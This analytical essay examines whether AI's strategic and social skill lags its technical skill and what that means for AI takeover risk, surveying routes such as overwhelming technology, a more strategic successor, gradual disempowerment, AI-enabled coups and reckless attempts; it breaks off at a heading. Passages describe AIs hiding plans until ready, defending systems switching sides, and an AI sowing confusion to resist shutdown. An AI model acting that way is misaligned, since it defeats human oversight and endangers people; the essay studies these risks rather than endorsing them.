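# Whether AI's strategic and social skill lags its technical skill, and what a lag would mean for takeover risk

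## The claim and what has to be true for it to hold

An AI takeover, or loss of control, happens when AI systems gain power over human affairs that people did not intend to give them and cannot take back. Some people argue that an AI would need more than skill at mathematics and programming to do this. They say it would also have to plan for years among rivals who respond to its moves, and to persuade, bargain with and deceive people. They expect AI to acquire these abilities later than technical ones, because nobody can quickly check whether it has used them well.

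A computer program can check a short formal mathematical proof line by line and accept or reject it in seconds, so a developer can run the checker millions of times while training a model. The results of a plan to win over a government become clear only years later, if at all. Ministers change, unrelated crises intervene, and historians may still disagree about whether the planners were clever or lucky. Developers also can't rerun the elections to test the plan again.

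If that difference matters as much as the argument supposes, AI will pass expert humans in technical skill before it passes them in strategic and social skill. The lag is the time between these two events. Technical skill is ability at tasks whose results people can check, such as mathematics, programming and engineering. Strategic skill is the ability to choose and adjust plans over months or years while other agents respond. Social skill is the ability to model, persuade, negotiate with, deceive and organise people or other agents.

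### Training and checking

The systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude start with pretraining. As the Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes it, the model receives a stretch of text with the last word missing and assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. A separate program then adjusts the model's weights to make the missing word more probable. Developers repeat this over an enormous number of web pages, books and transcripts, and the model learns the patterns of language and much of what people have written about. It needs further training to hold a conversation or work through a hard mathematics problem. For some of that training, paid workers choose the best of several replies, and developers train the model on their choices.

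In reinforcement learning (RL), a model tries actions and an algorithm adjusts it towards those that score well, so the quality of the training depends on the quality of the score. Human ratings are slow and expensive, and a rater can like a bad answer. A verifiable reward avoids these problems because it is a training signal that a program computes automatically and reliably, such as a passed test or a checked proof. The model can then attempt a problem thousands of times, and each success or failure changes its weights without anyone reading the attempt.

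The AI researcher Jason Wei turned this into a general rule in 2025 in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easily its answers can be checked. Five properties make a task verifiable in Wei's sense: everyone agrees what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks real quality, and many solutions to the same problem can easily be ranked by quality. A finished sudoku is trivial to check, while Wei's contrasting case, a novel diet of bison and broccoli, takes a moment to propose and years to test on a population. Winning over a government is much closer to the diet in how hard it is to verify.

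Wei's "law" is really a rule of thumb. The main evidence for it is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. But Wei also remarks that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, which weakens this evidence. The record is good evidence that AI can solve easy-to-check tasks, but much weaker evidence that it struggles with hard-to-check ones (those where telling good results from bad is slow, expensive or open to dispute), because few people were measuring its progress on them. A task can also become easy to check when someone does the preparatory work. Reading a stranger's code for errors is tedious, but once somebody has written thorough tests, checking any new solution takes moments.

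### Jaggedness

Wei expected the result to be a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI much smarter at verifiable tasks. Jaggedness is very uneven ability across tasks that people would expect to go together. In her talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's policy centre CSET, gives reasons to expect it to last. She attributes the rapid progress in mathematics and code to good reward signals, and says there is no good way to tell now which business strategies will work years later. Her other example is arranging a child's summer camps, which is not intellectually taxing but also has no obvious reward signal. So if AI does lag at strategy, the reason need not be that strategy is intellectually demanding.

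Toner also names causes unrelated to rewards. Some work depends on context that nobody can paste into a model, such as which guidance document is out of date and which colleague will grant an exception. Other work takes place among adversaries who want the system to fail. Both conditions are much more common in politics than in mathematics, so strategic skill could lag even if somebody solved the reward problem.

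In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure the unevenness. For each task, they subtract the human average μ from the model's score x and divide by the human standard deviation σ. The resulting z-score, z = (x − μ)/σ, is the number of standard deviations the model is above or below the human average. They clip extreme z-scores, for instance at 3 and −3. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the z-scores across all tasks, so a model that is equally far ahead of people at everything scores zero.

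In Morris and colleagues' worked example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below it on visual puzzles, which gives J = 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47 above the average, and J fell to 0.91. Unevenness can evidently shrink a good deal in one generation of models. The example is little evidence about strategic skill, though, since both tests have answer keys. Morris and colleagues conjecture, but don't show, that reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards may increase jaggedness by optimizing models for particular tasks.

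### Technical skill at the end of 2026

In mathematics, the technical half of the claim already holds. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that a large group of its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The proof shows that the equations describing fluid flow can break down, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that it passed a formal check in Lean, a programming language for machine-checked proofs. AI's score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard problems with automatically verifiable answers, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). In July 2026 two Chinese companies announced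 perfect scores on that month's International Mathematical Olympiad, as The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* reported. The best AI results a year earlier were 35 points out of 42, a gold-medal score, from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, according to Chen's *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026).

The Yale Review essay warns that benchmark scores often overstate a system's ability, because the questions or near copies of them may have been in its training data. That is a fair worry about many tests, but it doesn't explain well how a system could produce a proof that settled an open problem. Mathematicians are also using AI more. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use in August 2026, up from 4% in April.

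But technical skill is itself uneven. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on an index of mathematical ability but scored 164 on the software engineering version, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. The gaps are small, but they mean that the lag has no single starting date, since AI may pass the experts in one technical field well before another.

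### The five premises

Getting from uneven training to a limit on takeover takes five premises.

1. Takeover needs strategic and social competence.
2. Superior strategy pays enough to matter.
3. Strategic and social skills are hard to train directly.
4. Technical training does not supply them by transfer, that is, by improvement on one kind of task that comes from training on another.
5. Speed and numbers do not replace them.

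The conclusion is that there will be a period when AI is technically superior but limited in strategy, and that an AI that wanted to take over during this period would probably lack the means. Premises 3 and 4 are meant to show that the lag exists, and the other three that it would protect people.

The fullest statement of the view that takeover requires strategic skill is *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. It focuses on the abilities of world-class chief executives, military officers and statesmen, which include predicting people and groups, persuading them, building coalitions, and planning and gathering resources over years. It mainly claims that existential risks from AI will come "no sooner than" agents with human-level strategic ability, and probably soon after. On this view, the danger begins when AI matches people, but the lag ends only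 when AI passes expert humans, so the lag could stop providing protection before it ends.

The essay also does not predict a lag. Its author suspects that some abilities irrelevant to takeover may be harder for AI to acquire than strategy, and notes that an AI can pay or persuade people to do what it cannot do itself. A lag might arise if AI improves itself through very fast research, because it would have to learn about humans almost entirely without dealing with them in real time, and perhaps nobody can become a superhuman strategist that way. The author considers this possibility but does not find it plausible. A commenter argued that AI tools also make people better strategists, so the human standard keeps rising. The author agreed, but replied that AI systems could copy many of the same improvements.

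Premise 2, about how much superior strategy helps, is distinct from premise 1 because a takeover might require some minimum of competence while anything beyond that minimum adds almost nothing. A driver, for example, must know how to steer but gains little on a crowded motorway from steering like a champion. In that case, an AI with ordinary judgment and extraordinary engineering skill would be at little disadvantage, and its weakness as a strategist would not be a reason for reassurance.

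Premise 3, that direct training is difficult, rests on the verifier's law. Another LessWrong post, *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, agrees that high-level strategy gets "sparse or absent feedback from reality" and depends on human evaluation. But it predicts that strategy will be significantly easier to train than philosophy, which has the same problem, because people have a clearer idea of what good strategy is and because high-level strategy is continuous with low- and mid-level strategy, which is easier to train. If that continuity exists, developers could train AI on the lower levels and hope that the skill transfers to the higher ones.

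Premise 4 concerns whether skill in one domain carries over to others. The Yale Review essay quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people", which supports the premise. By contrast, a commenter on the strategic competence post expects strategic skill largely to track general capability. The premise also omits pretraining, another possible source of strategic skill, which has already exposed models to a vast amount of human writing about politics, war, business and love. Sutskever argued in 2023 that a network learning to predict such text learns about people's "hopes, dreams, and motivations". A defender of the lag therefore has to hold that pretraining also fails to produce expert strategic skill, perhaps because imitating what people wrote does not make a model more skilled than they were.

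Premise 5 is needed because an AI might make up for middling judgment by running as thousands of copies that work around the clock and trying many approaches where a human politician tries one.

The full argument requires all five premises to hold. Someone who gives each premise a probability of 80%, and treats them as independent, should give the conclusion about 33%. But the premises are not really independent. For example, if models learn only the narrow behavior their rewards reinforce, that supports both the premise that direct training is difficult and the premise that skills don't transfer, so the joint probability is higher than 33%. A premise can also be partly false, in which case the lag is shorter or protects less but does not disappear.

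### Weak now, late to improve, or limited for good

People who doubt AI's strategic ability may mean that it is weak now, that it will improve late, or that it can never become very strong. These claims need different evidence.

Direct tests can show whether AI is weak at these skills now by comparing current models with skilled people at forecasting, negotiation, or running a business for several months. The results go out of date fast and, on their own, are a poor guide to the future. For example, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, AI scored 2% on the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark shortly before 2025 began, and then 24% once OpenAI's o3 model appeared. In December 2024, according to Todd, the median answer in a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve an open problem of the Millennium kind until about 2054. Someone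 who inferred from the 2% score that AI's mathematical skill would come late would have been wrong within two years.

The argument depends on the claim that AI's strategic skill will improve later than its technical skill, so the evidence has to compare how fast each improves. This requires testing successive models on both kinds of task to see whether the gap widens or closes. Research on training also matters because it can explain why a gap would persist. If the gap closed with each generation, that would be strong evidence against a long lag, even if AI were still behind the best human strategists today.

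Even if AI's strategic skill improves late, it does not follow that its ceiling is low. Toner says explicitly that lasting jaggedness is consistent with AI becoming better than humans at most or all things in the long run. Arguing for a low ceiling requires evidence about the world more than about AI, namely how predictable politics and war are, and how much better the best strategists do than the merely competent. A low ceiling is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. If the ceiling is low because events are too chaotic for anyone to steer, then human strategists face the same ceiling, an AI that lags behind them is at very little disadvantage, and premise 2 (that superior strategy helps enough to matter) is false.

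## Which skills a takeover would need, and routes that need little strategy

The argument starts from the premise that an AI could not take over without strategic and social competence. Humans who seize power almost always need allies, good timing and a sense of how their rivals will react. But an AI might have far better technology than anyone else, or build a successor that is a better strategist than it is. People might also hand it power without any scheming on its part, or do the scheming for it. These are low-strategy routes, meaning they need little strategic or social competence from the AI. If any of them works, the premise is at least partly false.

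How much skill a takeover needs depends on how much control the AI must end up with. Paul Christiano, who founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, uses a demanding definition. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots" and even a US president who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Theft or sabotage would fall well short of that, because the AI's control has to survive the efforts of people who know about it and want to end it.

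### Bostrom's six superpowers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists six "superpowers" that would be particularly useful to an AI that wanted to control the world, as summarised in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 8*. Intelligence amplification, hacking and technology research are mainly technical. An AI would use them to make itself more intelligent, gain computing power and money, and develop things like weapons and surveillance. According to the lag argument, strategizing (achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition) and social manipulation (winning people's support and steering what they do) would come late. Economic productivity is a mixture, because an AI could earn money by writing software but would also have to judge customers, rivals and staff if it ran the company.

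Half of the list is therefore technical, but this doesn't settle much, because Bostrom does not claim that a takeover needs all six skills. One skill can also produce another. An AI that was very good at AI research, for example, might use that skill to build the social skills it lacked. Bostrom also sets a very high standard, counting a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization. Proving theorems, which AI did so well in 2026, is not on the list. Technology research is perhaps the nearest entry, but it usually also requires laboratories and factories.

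In Bostrom's example of a takeover, researchers build an AI that becomes the main force behind its own improvement. It perhaps acquires whatever superpowers it was missing, then prepares in secret with a robust long-term plan before acting openly. By the time this AI moves against people, it is an excellent strategist. The example fits the premise that takeover needs strategy, but it conflicts with the lag argument on timing, because the AI uses its technical skill to gain strategic skill before anyone can benefit much from the gap.

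Bostrom also describes an apparently low threshold for eventually taking over much of the accessible universe. A "wise singleton", a patient and internally coordinated agent with no opponents, could do so with no more than human intelligence, or with strength in only a few narrow areas. This suggests that an AI wouldn't need to be a brilliant strategist to keep power once nobody was resisting. But the scenario excludes opponents, who are the main reason an agent needs strategy.

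The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom the guide quotes, questions whether greater intelligence leads to power at all. Bostrom points out that a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans enormous physical power, but Davis answers that a much larger increase came before humans appeared and had no such effect. He suggests that a superintelligent computer might be to people as an elephant is to a mouse, much bigger but not in charge. This objection applies at least as strongly to an AI that is superior only in engineering as to one that excels at everything.

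In a discussion under the guide, one participant worried about an AI that could only trade shares but did it so well that it gathered a large part of the world's wealth. Another replied that the world would permanently close the stock markets before it let a single actor become that dominant. This is a guess about how governments would behave, but the general point is sound. Money is useful only while other people honour it, and the trading AI could not stop them from changing the rules. It would need either political skill or a kind of power that does not depend on rules.

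### Better than the best human groups

*Not all capabilities will be created equal*, by benwr, uses the term "strategically superhuman" for an AI agent that is better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. The three component skills are prediction, social skill and long-range planning.

Comparing an AI with groups sets a much higher bar than comparing it with one talented person. An AI that could beat a head of government in a debate might still lose to the whole government, with its ministers, diplomats and intelligence services.

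Benwr's standard for a strategically superhuman agent also includes resources. A reader objected that a small agent on a laptop, without much money, would hardly mean that humanity had lost. Benwr replied that such an agent would not be strategically superhuman, because strategic action depends on context and an agent needs the means to rival the most capable human groups. The reader still doubted that good strategy alone would bring dominance, but agreed that an AI with better-than-human strategy and about $10 billion could do "a fair bit of damage".

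This reply makes it harder to test benwr's main claim, that existential risk will come no sooner than AI agents with human-level strategic ability. If strategic ability includes money, weapons and everything else an agent can use, then any AI able to take over has plenty of it, even if its judgment is poor, and the claim is true almost by definition. The lag argument needs the narrower claim that an AI with poor judgment and poor social skill could not take over even with superb technology. That claim could be false, and the low-strategy routes are attempts to show that it is.

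Humans who use AI also keep raising the level of skill a takeover would need. One reader objected that AI might therefore become arbitrarily powerful without ever reaching that level. Benwr thought this possible in principle but did not put much hope in it, and gave brain-computer interfaces as an example of an aid that AI could not copy. The objection would be stronger during a lag, because people would have first-rate technical tools and judgment that the AI lacked. The size of that advantage is disputed. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, for instance, argue that extra strategic skill brings diminishing returns in an unpredictable world.

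### Overwhelming technology

The most direct challenge to the premise is that an AI with good enough technology would not need to outmanoeuvre anyone. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, came close to this view in an August 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Ryan Greenblatt*). He imagined AIs that excel at AI research, designing chips, building chip factories, and designing and operating robots. He thought such AIs could produce an "industrial explosion", building ever more computing power and machinery, and could radically transform the world "even if they're not that good at playing politics".

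The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested that someone who wanted to transform the eighteenth century could either learn to navigate Parliament or arrive with steamships, the telegraph and the Maxim gun (an early machine gun). With enough of this hardware, a lack of parliamentary skill would matter very little.

But the visitor in this picture already has the guns, while an AI would start with no factories of its own. It would need people to provide land, electricity, materials and permits for the years it took to build them, and the people it planned to overpower could still cut it off during that time. The AI would have to keep their cooperation, avoid alarming them and judge when it no longer needed them, which may take strategic skill. Transforming the world also falls short of controlling it. The inventors and factory owners of the industrial revolution changed nearly everything about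 how people lived, but governments could still tax and regulate them.

Christiano's second Hinton Lecture, given in Toronto in November 2026, gives some support to this reply. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports his warning that an AI resisting human control could "recruit human allies" and "play off humans with conflicting goals". If a government tried to shut AI down, the AI could also create confusion about who was really causing the trouble. Christiano thinks takeover may be close, and his account of it includes these social skills, though he said only that an AI could use them, not that it would have to.

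A defender of the technological route can answer that nobody would need persuading, because companies and governments already want more chips, robots and automated research, and fear that rivals will get them first. Greenblatt worries that AI systems could be building most of the future economy through research that people struggle to understand. The AI would then mainly have to work well and avoid suspicion until the technology was in place, which takes patience and some concealment but not political skill. Holden Karnofsky, who writes on AI risk, adds that very large numbers of AI copies could be dangerous even if none of them was smarter than a person.

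So the premise looks weak for an AI that already controls decisive technology, but much stronger for one that still must get it from wary people. Most of the disagreement is about whether people would become wary in time.

### A successor that is a better strategist

An AI that is poor at strategy could instead help build one that is good at it. Christiano (2026) argues in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that once AI can do all AI research, each improvement in training produces more and better automated researchers, which then find further improvements. This feedback might be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power. Six months of it could bring more algorithmic progress than researchers have made in the nearly ten years since they invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Christiano expects the result to be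 superintelligence, AI that is much better than people at almost everything.

This route mainly needs skill in AI research, which is mostly technical and unusually easy to check. Greenblatt points out that developers can train a model on thousands of small experiments, such as getting a small language model to a given level of accuracy faster. A researcher trying to double the speed of training can see when the job is half done, whereas a mathematician often can't tell whether a half-finished proof is close to working. Successful improvements also tend to add up without interfering with one another. Greenblatt thinks choosing very large experiments is the hardest part to check, because a company gets only a few tries at them. This route therefore still requires some roughly strategic judgment about computers, though not about people.

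The first AI would not need to scheme or even want a takeover, because its developers would order it to build the successor. If the successor then took over, the premise that a takeover needs strategic skill would be correct in a narrow sense, because the AI that gained power would be an able strategist. But the lag would protect people only until the first AI had finished its research.

Patel doubts that automated research would produce a good strategist. The automated researchers would have to tell whether the next model was better at running a business or negotiating a trade deal, and both are hard to put into a self-contained test. Patel's benchmark was an AI that could enter Texas politics in the 1940s and outmanoeuvre Lyndon Johnson. Some critics deny that automated research can supply strategic skill at all. But Greenblatt expects training on a wide variety of tasks to carry over fairly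 well, and real tasks lasting a few days to provide some feedback.

Forecasts of when this could happen vary widely. Christiano says OpenAI has predicted that AI might be able to do all of AI research within 18 months, and his own estimate runs from several months to several years. Greenblatt's median is around 2030 or 2031, and he expects about four or five years' worth of progress in a single year after that. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), Ege Erdil puts the chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50%. Even a chance of about 20% is a serious objection to relying on a long lag.

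### Christiano's estimates

Christiano has estimated the risk several times, for different periods and under different conditions. In the statement of 9 September 2026, he put the "all-things-considered" risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at "4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years". He described the figures as a way to communicate subjective beliefs, and did not claim to have a model that produces precise or stable estimates.

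In the first Hinton Lecture in November, according to Wells, Christiano said there was a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He put the chance over those three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible, but hoped it was lower because he hoped governments would slow AI down. In an interview published on 16 November (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he described the danger over the coming year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He put it at "significantly more than a 10% risk" if developers went at full speed and took no precautions that slowed them significantly. He also saw "maybe a 1/3 chance that we have superintelligence within one year" if development did not slow. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) notes that he was speaking as a private citizen and not for OpenAI's board.

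The one-year figure rose from 4% to roughly 10% in about two months. The coin-flip estimate, unlike the September estimate, assumes that development continues as fast as possible, so it is not a further rise from 15%.

These numbers are for systems that Christiano describes in the interview as "much better than humans at almost everything", not for poor strategists. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying that the automation of AI development is his main short-term worry. If a takeover within the year would require superintelligence, the full-speed figures imply that superintelligence would lead to takeover significantly more than 30% of the time (10% divided by one third). Someone who expects a long lag can accept that conditional risk and still reject the forecast, by denying that AI will be superhuman at almost everything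 so soon.

That denial has some basis. Constantin reports that Christiano changed his view partly because OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. Those results are excellent evidence of technical skill, but they are also what we would expect if AI's political judgment lagged behind. Christiano's answer, in Patel's summary, is that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that left humans with very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. Christiano also cites recent incidents as public evidence that AI agents may really try to undermine human control, but these bear more on what AI might attempt than on how good a strategist it is.

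### People handing over power step by step

In each route so far, an AI overpowers or outwits people. Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* sketched a more gradual loss of control, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how such a loss could happen without any coordinated attempt by AI to gain power.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why economies and governments serve people at all. They think votes, strikes and consumer choices matter less than the fact that these systems cannot run without human work. In the United States, payments for labour have made up about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. Companies pay people to work, then compete to sell them what they want. If AI does the work instead, most of that money no longer goes to workers, and companies have less reason to offer what workers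 want. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits likewise has little incentive to represent its citizens.

Employers would make the change themselves, because a company that insisted on close human oversight could lose to competitors that did not. People might stay fairly rich through investments or government payments and still lose most of their influence over economic decisions. In a worse version, AI systems outcompete humans for land, energy and raw materials until people cannot afford necessities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and multi-agent, since no single agent brings it about, and lists the competency involved as "variable".

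This route mainly requires AI to be good enough and cheap enough at ordinary jobs, but some of those jobs are strategic. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI eventually to make better and faster decisions about investment and resource allocation, and they include governing among the work that people could give up. If AI lagged at strategy, boards and ministries would have a reason to keep humans at the top for longer. That would slow the process, but it would not protect the wages of everyone below them. The humans at the top may also have little control if they cannot follow what their organisations' AI systems are doing.

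The best reply is that people would fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only the feedback that makes things worse, and that society in their account slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People sometimes respond to what they think a technology will do to them before it does anything. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly expect a bank to fail cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. Fear of AI could similarly lead to mass movements and abrupt reversals long before people had lost their influence. Someone would then need the political skill to defeat that opposition.

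Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They expect companies that gain from replacing workers to spend their growing wealth on influencing policy and public opinion, which makes resistance harder. The political skill could then come from human executives and lobbyists who want profits and have no interest in an AI takeover. Jedlička argues that the future could branch, reverse or change suddenly, and that the conflict could itself be very disruptive, but he does not predict that resistance would succeed. A smooth, gradual loss of control is therefore less likely than it first appears, but people could still lose control to AI that never had to outwit them.

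### Humans who supply the strategy

An AI also needs less strategic skill if a human plans the seizure of power. In *AI-enabled coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) think the people most likely to stage such a coup are the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that it could happen even in an established democracy. These leaders and officials are usually experienced at politics already, but they often don't have enough people willing to help them.

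A coup normally depends on soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse an order or warn others. An AI workforce loyal only to its leaders would remove that check. Forethought also warns that AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and that a few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

A loyal AI workforce has to be competent and obedient, but its human leaders can decide what it should do. Davidson and colleagues nevertheless focus on AI that surpasses top human experts in areas critical to seizing power, including strategic planning, persuasion, weapons development and cyber offence. They do not try to show that an AI with poor strategic skill would be enough. The Future of Life Institute's notes to a podcast interview with Davidson also list persuasion, strategy and productivity as capabilities the AI would need. If AI lagged in strategy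 and persuasion, a coup would depend more on its leaders' talents. Some coups would fail as a result, but the lag would not restore the protection that came from needing thousands of willing helpers.

A successful coup isn't an AI takeover at first, because a person is in charge, but it could become one. A ruler who had replaced human soldiers and officials with AI would depend entirely on its continued obedience, and few people would be left who could restrain it. If the AI stopped obeying, it would have gained control without winning power by its own strategy. It would still have to keep that power, but organised opposition would already be weak, and its position would be closer to that of Bostrom's agent without opponents.

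Because this route depends heavily on who has access to AI, some of the best defences don't depend on the AI's strategic skill. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects audit their systems for secret loyalties and share those systems with several stakeholders, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers.

### Reckless attempts

An AI could also attempt a takeover that it had no realistic chance of completing. The attempt might require only one dangerous technical ability and none of the skills needed to hold power afterwards. If people regained control, the attempt would not count as a takeover, so it is consistent with the premise that a takeover requires strategic and social skill. But a failed attempt could still kill a great many people, which makes that premise less reassuring.

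Poor judgment might even make reckless attempts more common, because an AI that misjudged its chances might act when a better strategist would expect to lose and usually wait. An AI that judged its chances correctly could also act early if it expected a more capable system with different goals to overtake it.

But a failed attempt would warn people. Governments could respond with stricter security and closer monitoring, which would make takeover harder for a later AI. How much this helps depends on the damage from the first attempt and on whether people recognise what happened. Christiano's second lecture gives a reason to doubt that they would, since an ordinary person might not know whether to blame AI, a government or a technology company.

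### Where the premise holds

The table sets each route against the skills that the AI itself would need.

| Route | Skill the AI needs | Where strategy may return | Does takeover need a strategically competent AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwhelming technology | Scientific research, engineering and robotics at a level far beyond everyone else's | Keeping people's cooperation while the AI still depends on them | Yes, while it depends on wary people; probably not once it controls decisive technology |
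| A more strategic successor | AI research | The successor has to acquire strategic skill from somewhere | Yes for the successor, no for the AI that builds it |
| Handing over power step by step | Good, cheap performance of ordinary jobs, including some management | Overcoming a public backlash; replacing people in top positions | Mostly no, unless there is strong resistance that human interests do not overcome |
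| Humans who supply the strategy | Obedient, competent work, perhaps with expert military or cyber skill | Planning the coup; keeping power if the AI later stops obeying | Mostly no, if the human leaders are capable |
| Reckless attempts | One dangerous technical ability | Holding power after the attack | Yes for lasting control, no for great harm |

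## Whether better strategy keeps paying in an unpredictable world

An AI that still needs things from wary people must have some strategic skill, but premise 2 of the lag argument also requires that more skill would help it enough to matter. Barak and Edelman doubt this in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), and argue that an AI would gain little from plans too elaborate for people to follow.

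### Long-term AI against humans with short-term AI

Barak and Edelman sort goals by how people can judge the result. A short-term goal ends in a product that people can evaluate on its own merits, such as software or a scientific paper. A long-term goal needs a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until someone has carried it out. Choosing shares to hold for a week is short-term, while maximising a company's value over a decade is long-term. Designing a bridge counts as short-term even though the bridge has to stand for decades, because engineers can test its stability before anyone builds it.

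Barak and Edelman expect AI to pass humans in many technical and creative fields, and they accept for the sake of argument that someone could build a capable AI with long-term goals. But to take over, that AI would have to beat humans who had powerful AI of their own, with only short-term goals, to write their code, secure their computers and analyse their data. Barak and Edelman compare two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, the other run entirely by AI. Both can have excellent engineers, so to win, the all-AI firm needs a chief executive much better than the human one.

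The human chief executive could also have an AI adviser. It might recommend selling a product at a loss and explain that this would raise the firm's market share, and the human could later check whether it had. An AI chief executive might instead choose a strategy that had no short explanation and worked only if the firm followed it to the end. Chess programs find moves like this, such as a queen sacrifice that works because the program has an answer to every possible reply, and to every reply after that. A company's board would have to trust such a plan blindly. Barak and Edelman doubt that a board would, and they see little or no evidence that such plans work outside games.

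They also think long-term AI would be hard to train. If every step carries a 1% risk of a dead end, about 37% of attempts get through 100 steps, but only about one in 23,000 gets through 1,000. A system rewarded only at the end would therefore almost never learn anything from the longer task.

Paul Christiano commented on the LessWrong version of *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*. He also doubted that an AI would outwit humanity with brilliant long-range plans, and agreed that short, well-defined decisions would probably suit AI best. But he objected that people would come to rely on AI to restrain other AI, and that the systems defending them might join the other side. The contest between the two firms assumes that the human chief executive's AI engineers are loyal. If they aren't, the humans could lose even to an AI with mediocre strategic skill.

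Another commenter asked what the human at the top would contribute. The chief executive of Amazon can read perhaps 1,000 pages of reports in a day, and the commenter guessed that an AI could absorb about 30 million times as much of the company's data. A human who sets strategy from short summaries misses patterns that show up only in the full data. The human could instead approve whatever the AI advisers' analysis implies, but then the AIs would be setting the strategy. In chess, teams of a human and a program beat programs alone in the 1990s and 2000s, but the programs then improved so much that the human partner had nothing to add.

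Barak answered a similar point by saying that people choose leaders largely by whose interests they seem to serve. An AI would face prejudice and might have to be "twice as good" to get the same job. That could keep AI out of top posts for some time, but it is a claim about trust and doesn't show that an AI would be no better at the work.

### What leaders' test scores can show

Barak and Edelman support their argument with Swedish men's scores on the army's entrance tests, as reported in a study by Dal Bó and colleagues.

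| Occupation | Average cognitive score (standard deviations above the mean) | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |

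Doctors score higher on cognitive tests than the heads of large companies and earn a third as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers. They also think companies that pay their chief executives so much would already hire cleverer ones if it helped.

The comparison with the top 0.1%, who are at least about three standard deviations above the mean, is unfair to the leaders. The army grades recruits from 1 to 9, with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, so no occupation could average more than two standard deviations above the mean.

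Selection is a bigger problem. Several commenters noted that a chief executive also needs charm, experience, luck and emotional intelligence, and that people who have all of these are rarely the most intelligent. Suppose that success depends on ten unrelated, equally important traits, and that a board finds someone three standard deviations above average overall. That person's expected score on any one trait is 3/√10, or about 0.95. The heads of large Swedish companies scored close to this on the army's test, even though the benefits of extra intelligence never diminish in this example.

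The table also contains some evidence against its compilers' view, since the average score among chief executives rises with company size. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* cited another study of the Swedish data, *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, which found that cognitive ability rises steadily with the logarithms of both company assets and pay, though the effect is not very large. Edelman conceded that the point about chief executives might be the weakest in the essay. He added that if cleverer executives do perform better, advice from short-term AI might give ordinary ones the same benefit.

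The scores also come only from humans, so they can't show what would happen with an AI that surpassed the best executives by much more than those executives surpass everyone else. Barak accepted that something might change far outside the human range, but saw no evidence that it would. The data are therefore weak evidence either way about superhuman strategy.

### How far ahead a planner can see

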